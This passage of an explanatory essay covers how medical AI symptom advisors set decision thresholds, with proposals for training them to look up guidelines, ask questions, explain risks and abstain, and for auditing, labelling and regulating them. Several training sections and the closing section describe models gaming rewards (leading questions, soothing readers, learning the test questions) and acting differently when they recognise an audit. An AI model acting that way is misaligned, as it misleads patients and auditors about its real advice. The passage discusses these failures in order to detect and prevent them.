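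A single fine-tuned model detected missing costs well but still made the wrong decision in 12% to 27% of the complete cases. The system in the last row uses two models. The first checks for missing costs and stops if it finds any. Otherwise, the second model, which was trained only on complete cases, works through the costs in writing. It got 2% to 18% of its decisions wrong. For the smallest Gemma model, the two-model system did about as well as the single model.

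A symptom advisor would need more than this. The prompt listed the costs that might be missing, but someone who describes a cough gives no such hint. The lowest threshold was 9%, but cautious users need thresholds nearer 2%. The models also learned to withhold a decision whenever a cost was missing, although under the shared-action rule a patient with a 0.5% or 40% risk can get advice without that cost. Developers could add cases like these and use code to work out the right response from the advice at 5:1 and 50:1. Models would also need to learn how to obtain a missing cost once they notice it, which Yamin and colleagues leave to future work.

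The designs below for guidelines, questions and displays are proposals. Abstention has been the subject of several training experiments.

### Looking up a guideline threshold

A model shouldn't rely on memorised thresholds, because guidelines change, as the American one for statins did in 2026. Developers could train the model to retrieve the current guideline and then check the outcome, time period, action, risk calculator and health system before using the threshold. They would reward it for getting each check right and penalise it most for applying a threshold that fails one.

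A model could take a shortcut by recognising the topic and giving a well-known number, such as 3% for anything involving cancer. Developers could penalise this by training on two versions of one case. In the first, an English GP asks whether to make an urgent referral, so the 3% threshold applies. In the second, a patient with the same symptoms asks whether to see a GP, and 3% is only an upper limit on the threshold. Developers could also put an altered guideline in the training environment, with a threshold of 4% instead of 3%, so that a model answering from memory would lose the reward. They would need to include enough cases where a guideline does apply, or the model could learn to reject every guideline as unsuitable.

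### Asking only when the answer matters

Developers could train the advisor to ask pivotal questions by using simulated users with hidden cost ratios. They would penalize the advisor according to the cost of its final advice to the user, and add a small penalty for each question. In the earlier example with four equally likely ratios, if the penalty per question were 3% of the cost of a false alarm, asking would be worthwhile at a risk of 2.5% or 8% but not at 15%.

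If the charge is too low, the model will learn to ask everyone. If it is too high, the model will never ask. Several versions of the same case can expose these habits and others:

| Training case | Rewarded response | Shortcut it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| 8% risk, no stated preference | Ask about the trade-off | Never asking |
| 0.5% risk, no stated preference | Advise waiting | Always asking |
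| 8% risk, user has said they would make 20 needless visits to avoid one miss | Advise a visit | Asking for what the user has already said |
| 8% risk, user answers that 5 needless visits would be their limit | Advise waiting | Asking and then ignoring the answer |

The model might also learn to ask leading questions, such as "You'd rather be safe, wouldn't you?", because they quickly produce a clear answer. Some simulated users should therefore be easy to lead into an answer that contradicts their hidden ratio. The reward should depend on the hidden ratio, not on how satisfied the user seems. Some users should also misunderstand fair questions, since asking becomes worthless when enough answers are wrong.

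Li, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to choose medical questions by how much harm each was expected to prevent, which is some evidence that this kind of training can work. The model asked about symptoms, and learning to ask about values may be harder.

### Explaining the consequences

Code supplies the numbers in a display, so training can focus on the words around them. An automatic check would compare every number in the model's explanation with the calculated table and penalise any that differ or have no source. A second reward would measure how well people understand the display by asking them questions after they read it, such as how many of 100 similar patients are ill and what a two-week delay would do to them.

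If the reward depends only on correct numbers, a model can earn it with a dense page that nobody can follow. If the reward depends on readers' approval, the model may learn to soothe them. It could also learn which questions readers will be asked and leave out everything else, so the questions should vary.

A model could pass all these checks and still push everyone towards the same choice. To catch this, developers could give the same display to two groups of readers and ask them to choose on behalf of patients with different values. For a patient with an 8% risk, readers given a ratio of 5:1 should choose to wait, and those given 50:1 should choose a visit. The model would earn the full reward only if both groups chose correctly. Language models could stand in for most of the readers to save money, but the advisor might then learn to write explanations that only other models understand,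 so patients would need to test a sample.

### Abstaining at a stated confidence

Kalai and colleagues proposed adding an explicit confidence target to test questions. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

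q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when q is above t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points.

Stating the target is not enough to make models follow it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., 2026) reported that four leading models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models barely adjusted to rising penalties, and that results improved when a rule outside the model compared its stated confidence with the target.

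A high abstention rate can be misleading because it may reflect the prompt's wording rather than the target. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models. At a target of 75%, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

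Early attempts to train this behaviour had similar problems. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training with a random target for each question. The model didn't learn to adapt to the target, and it abstained too often even when the target was zero. Moon fine-tuned one model on targets of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at the 50% target but only 17% at 30%, a looser target it hadn't been trained on. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised its answer rate at a 75% target from 1% to over 90%. Training on four targets made the answer rate fall steadily as the target rose, but adding the same sentence still stopped the model from abstaining.

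He et al. found a reason why earlier training with random targets failed. The usual training algorithm samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers are wrong and four are abstentions. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. After the division, each wrong answer scores −1 and each abstention +1 at both targets, so the model can't learn from the size of the penalty. He et al. removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets, where the penalties would otherwise dominate training.

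With these changes, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to follow the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, its abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. This is good evidence against the suggestion in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) that one model can't handle many different penalties. But 81% is below the 90% target, and on a set of obscure factual questions the model did worse than it would have by always abstaining.

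For symptom advice, the rewards need another change, because a confidence target treats false alarms and misses alike. Telling people with an 8% risk to wait is right for 92% of them, so a model with a 90% target could give that advice however bad a miss would be. Developers could instead use the penalties from the three-action rule, subtracting 1 point for a false alarm, k for a miss and d for a handover. If they set d too low, the model will learn to hand over everyone.

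Changing one cost at a time would penalise that shortcut. With k at 10, the model should hand over the 8% patient when a handover costs 0.5, but advise waiting when it costs 0.95. It should tell a patient with chest pain to go straight to hospital if the handover would take hours. Developers should also repeat each case with harmless changes to the prompt, such as a request for a short reply, and penalise the model if its decision changes.

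If the advisor can run code, the developers may not need to train abstention, since the code can apply the three-action rule to the model's probability. In Moon's experiments, a threshold applied outside the model scored better than the fine-tuned model at targets from 30% to 75%. But this advantage depended on calibrating the confidence scores with suitable data. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, the outside threshold could do worse than always abstaining.

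## How could each option be audited?

A product's threshold may differ from the one its developer trained for, because hidden instructions or a lower reasoning level can shift it. An outside body doesn't need to see inside the model to measure the threshold that patients get.

### Running the audit

The auditor first chooses one action and one outcome, such as seeing a doctor this week and being diagnosed with a serious illness within 30 days. Cases can come from clinic or telephone advice line records, with enough follow-up to show who was ill. Most should have risks between about 2% and 17%, where the advice depends on the costs. If the auditor includes extra ill patients to save money, it must reweight the results to match the real proportion of ill patients before judging calibration. It should also keep the cases private so that developers can't train on them.

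The auditor then asks for the probability and the advice in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues did in the triage study, and repeats each request several times. It should use the same app as patients do, with the product's own instructions in place. These invented results for 600 cases show what comes back:

| Probability the advisor gives | Cases | Advice was to see a doctor | Turned out to be ill |
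|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 17 | 1 |
| 5% | 100 | 27 | 2 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 100 | 73 | 8 |
| 20% | 100 | 88 | 10 |
| 40% | 100 | 100 | 21 |

Fitting the logistic choice model to the first three columns gives a threshold of 10%, which implies a cost ratio of 9:1. If the 600 cases are independent, the 95% interval for the threshold is about 9% to 11%, or cost ratios from 10:1 to 8:1.

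Yamin and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of the cases, with repeats allowed, and redoing the estimate each time. An auditor who has written 60 vignettes in 10 versions each should draw whole vignettes instead of single versions. If the advisor nearly always treats the versions of a vignette alike, there are effectively about 60 observations rather than 600, and the interval is about three times as wide, from 7% to 13%, or from 14:1 to 6.5:1.

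The last column gives the ratio in practice. Only 5 of the 100 people whom the advisor put at 10% were ill, which suggests a ratio of 19:1. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. But the advisor overstated the risk roughly twofold in every row, predicting 92 ill people when there were 47. If the auditor assumes the same overstatement throughout, all 47 cases can be used, and the plausible range for the ratio narrows to about 14:1 to 26:1. This advisor is more cautious in practice than its own probabilities suggest.

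The auditor next repeats the whole exercise with one thing changed at a time. These results are also invented:

| What changed | Average stated probability | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.3% | 9:1 |
| A friend in the story says it's probably nothing | 15.1% | 4:1 |
| The patient writes in Spanish | 9.8% | 9:1 |
| The company releases a new model version | 15.6% | 19:1 |

The friend's reassurance and the switch to Spanish both led to fewer visits, but for different reasons. The reassurance raised the threshold from 10% to 20%, which the developer could correct by applying the threshold in code. Writing in Spanish lowered the advisor's risk estimates, so the developer would need to improve those estimates. The new version has a threshold of 5% and would send the patient with an 8% risk to the doctor, whereas the old one would usually have advised waiting.

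An auditor who tries 20 harmless changes should expect about one to look significant by chance, and should therefore check any surprising result on fresh cases. The product also has to stay the same during the audit. Yamin and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone can check their analysis, but nobody can rerun the tests on the version of ChatGPT Health that started the debate. So auditors should save every reply with its date and version, and developers should keep old versions available for retesting.

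### Testing a guideline default

An advisor can cite a guideline and still use a different threshold. To check, the auditor writes cases with risks just below and just above the cited threshold. For the American statin guideline, the patients might have PREVENT risks of 4%, 4.8%, 5.2% and 6%, with no other reason for a statin. The advisor should suggest discussing a statin for the first two patients and recommend one for the last two. If its advice changes at any other point, it isn't using the threshold it cited.

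The patient at 6% also tests whether the advisor uses the current guideline. An advisor that tells this patient they fall below the American threshold is probably still using the old 7.5%. The auditor should add cases where the cited threshold doesn't apply, such as an English user with a 2% risk of cancer who asks whether to see a GP. Citing the 3% rule as a reason to stay at home would be a serious failure.

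To audit disclosure, the auditor checks whether the advisor states the patient's own risk and the guideline's name, year and threshold, then compares the guideline details with the published text. This matters most when the advice is to wait.

### Testing whether it asks and listens

To check that the advisor asks only questions whose answers could change its recommendation, the auditor can use pairs of cases in which the user leaves out the same preference but one medical fact raises the risk from 8% to 40%. The advisor should ask about the preference when the risk is 8% and recommend a visit immediately when it is 40%. The auditor should report needless questions and missed questions separately. In tests by Li and colleagues, strong models mostly erred by stopping when they should have acted, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

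The next test is whether the user's answer changes the advice. In one copy of the 8% case, the user says they would accept at most five needless visits to find one illness. In the other, they would accept 50. The advisor should recommend waiting in the first case and going in the second.

The auditor should score these as pairs, because an advisor that sends everybody to the doctor gets half of the individual answers right but none of the pairs. The stated risk should also stay at 8% in both copies. Some users should express the same limits indirectly, for example by saying they can't keep taking time off work for nothing.

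### Testing a display

Whether people understand a display matters only if its numbers are right. A program can easily check the arithmetic by recalculating every figure from the stated probability, but checking the probability itself takes far more data. An auditor needs known outcomes for roughly 700 people who were told "8 in 100" to confirm that their actual risk is within about two percentage points of 8%.

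Users should then read the display and explain the trade-off in their own words. Someone with an 8% risk should be able to say that about 11 or 12 people would make a needless visit for each illness found. The auditor should recruit people who resemble the advisor's users, including some who are unwell or find numbers hard, and compare them with a group that saw only the recommendation. If both groups do equally well, the display adds nothing to their understanding.

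The auditor can also show half the readers the same facts in a different order, with the 92 healthy people first. If many more readers in that half choose to wait, the decision depends on the layout as well as on the patients' values.

### Testing abstention

A system can abstain equally often for two groups and still harm one of them much more. Suppose it abstains on 1,000 people in each group and refers them to a clinician. All have an 8% risk, so 80 in each group are ill. If 80% of the first group reach a clinician but only 40% of the second do, 16 ill people go without care in the first group and 48 in the second. The auditor therefore has to follow up the people who got no advice to find out whether they saw a clinician, and report the results by income, language, age and distance from a clinic.

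To judge whether abstaining was worthwhile, the auditor also needs to know what the system would have advised. The developer could have the system record a provisional recommendation that the user doesn't see. The auditor would then compare the actual outcomes with those expected if users had followed that recommendation. If the recorded advice was to go to hospital immediately, the system should not have withheld it.

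Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which AI screens requests for treatment in six American states, shows what such records can reveal. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If all the changes were approvals, the clinicians approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, which gives them a reason to set a high threshold for approval.

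These figures show where to look, but they don't prove that the threshold was too high, because they don't show how many of the AI's own approvals were mistakes. The public has the figures only because Medicare's administrators kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them.

### "Values In the Model" labels

Patients and clinics also need the results of an audit in a form they can use. One proposal is a "Values In the Model" (VIM) label, modelled on the nutrition labels on food. It comes from Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE), a project whose second international conference met in Portland, Maine, in September 2025, as the HMS Center for Bioethics reports. The primary paper is *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026), published in the journal NEJM AI. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School led the work, according to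 the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

The paper describes a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. An AI system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. Both recommendations are defensible, and the patient can't see what influenced either one. A label would show whether a system tends to favor intervention or restraint, and whether its developer had tuned it to serve a particular payer.

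Developers would supply some of this information. The rest would come from testing the system on a library of cases in which values conflict and comparing its choices with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and other groups. As Basu explains, the labels would separate values about allocating resources from values about the care of one patient. For example, raising the threshold to protect scarce appointments would count as a value about resources, while a patient's dread of a missed cancer would count as a value about that patient's care.

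Nobody maintains these labels yet. Basu reports that the RAISE statement found no existing organisation that combines the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) proposes an international study of the triage decisions people make and the ones they think they ought to make, and its results could provide part of the reference material. Whoever maintained the labels would have to keep replacing the test cases, because widely used ones end up in the training data of new models.

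A single label can't describe a model whose default changes with the subject. In Basu's pilot study, GPT-5.2 rated its own advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in cardiology and 3 in oncology, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave itself 2 in both. Basu concludes that each domain needs its own label. The study had only one case per domain, so the difference may come from the cases, but the conclusion is sensible anyway. ChatGPT Health seemed to have a low threshold for recommending a doctor and a high one for recommending the emergency department, and neither "cautious" nor "relaxed" would describe both.

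Prompts also make auditing difficult. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kohane compared three models' triage choices with his own on 200 pairs of simulated patients. When he added examples of clinical decisions to the prompt, GPT-4 agreed with him more often and became more consistent, while Claude agreed with him less often and became less consistent. The models are old and Kohane was the only expert, but the experiment shows that the same added text can have opposite effects on two models. If a hospital adds its own instructions to a labelled model, the label may therefore no longer be accurate.

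The label should describe a finished product with a fixed version, instructions and reasoning level. The developer would need to issue a new label after changing any of these. Each action should have its own entry. For the invented advisor above, one entry could read "See a doctor this week: 9:1, falling to 4:1 when someone plays down the symptoms". The numbers should come from measuring the product's decisions, since models' descriptions of their own costs are unreliable.

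### What regulators require in late 2026

Neither the American rules on clinical decision support and health records nor the EU AI Act expressly requires a developer to disclose a decision threshold or the costs behind it. Some of these rules do require information that would help an auditor work out the threshold and costs.

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA published new guidance on that exemption on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Exempt software has to let a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendation. According to the National Law Review's summary, that involves stating the intended use clearly, describing the inputs, and explaining the methods, data sources, validation and limitations in plain language. A developer could mention the software's threshold under "methods", but the summary doesn't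 list thresholds or costs.

The guidance is even less useful for advice to patients. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it covers only tools for health professionals, not tools for consumers. The FDA also thinks a clinician may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is time-critical. It doesn't define "time-critical", so the developer of a sepsis alert can't tell from the guidance whether the exemption applies.

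The main American transparency rule for predictive tools in health records is about to end. Since January 2025, certified record software that offers such a tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic. These cover, for example, who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks and how well it performs. Developers must also apply risk management to these tools. In October, ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, published a final rule known as HTI-5 (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026), which ends both duties on 28 December.

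ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened this information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. Most commenters opposed the change, and some pointed out that the information was mainly useful to the hospital teams who buy and supervise these tools. These commenters have the better argument about thresholds, because a purchasing committee, unlike a nurse on a night shift, can renegotiate an alert's cost ratio.

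Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A hospital could also require disclosure of the threshold and the reasons for it, along with advance notice of any change. Patients who use a chatbot at home have no purchasing committee to negotiate these terms for them.

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring disclosure. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if the device needs outside assessment under EU law, as most diagnostic software does. The developer of a high-risk system must tell the organisations that use it how accurate it is and by which measures, and must keep technical documentation that explains what the system is designed to optimise for. A regulator could reasonably expect that explanation to include a cost ratio, but the Act doesn't mention one, and the documentation is for the authorities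 rather than patients.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028. A general chatbot may avoid these duties if its developer doesn't intend it for medical use, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

### What an audit can miss

Written cases contain the facts their author thought important. Real users forget to mention a medicine, describe chest pressure as indigestion, or stop replying halfway through. An audit that uses complete written cases can measure the advisor's threshold fairly well, but it will overstate how accurate the advisor's probabilities are in ordinary use. Actors who reveal facts only when the advisor asks would be a better test, and conversations with consenting patients who are followed up for a month would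 be better still.

The outcomes also depend on value judgements. In the triage study, 64 of 576 cases counted as emergencies under the strict definition and 640 of 1,248 under the broader one, which included patients whom physicians might have sent either to hospital or to a doctor within two days. An advisor that sends one of these borderline patients to a doctor the next day is right under the strict definition but wrong under the broader one.

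This problem can even distort the implied cost ratio. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient "requires emergency care", and the word "requires" includes a threshold. Suppose physicians think that anyone with at least a 5% risk of a heart attack requires emergency care. An advisor that copied them perfectly would recommend the hospital whenever it thought a patient was more likely than not to meet that standard, and the audit would give a ratio of 1:1. But the same advice has a ratio of 19:1 when measured against the risk of a heart attack. Auditors should therefore ask for the probability of a medical event, such as a heart attack within a week, and choose outcomes that don't depend on what a doctor decided to do.

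Records have a similar weakness, because an ill person who was never tested may appear healthy in them. If doctors rarely test young women for heart disease, the records will understate young women's risk, and an advisor that also underestimates it will look well calibrated. Testing a random sample of patients rated low-risk would reveal the error, if the test is safe enough to justify.

Finally, a system may behave differently when someone is testing it. Audit cases are easy to recognise if they are all tidy paragraphs followed by a request for a single probability. A developer could route them to a better model, or the model itself could answer them more carefully. To check for this, the auditor can also send some cases through ordinary accounts, written in ordinary language and spread over several weeks, and compare the advice with that from the open test. If the implied ratio is 20:1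 in the open test and 5:1 in the disguised one, the auditor should publish the 5:1 figure, because it is closer to what patients get.
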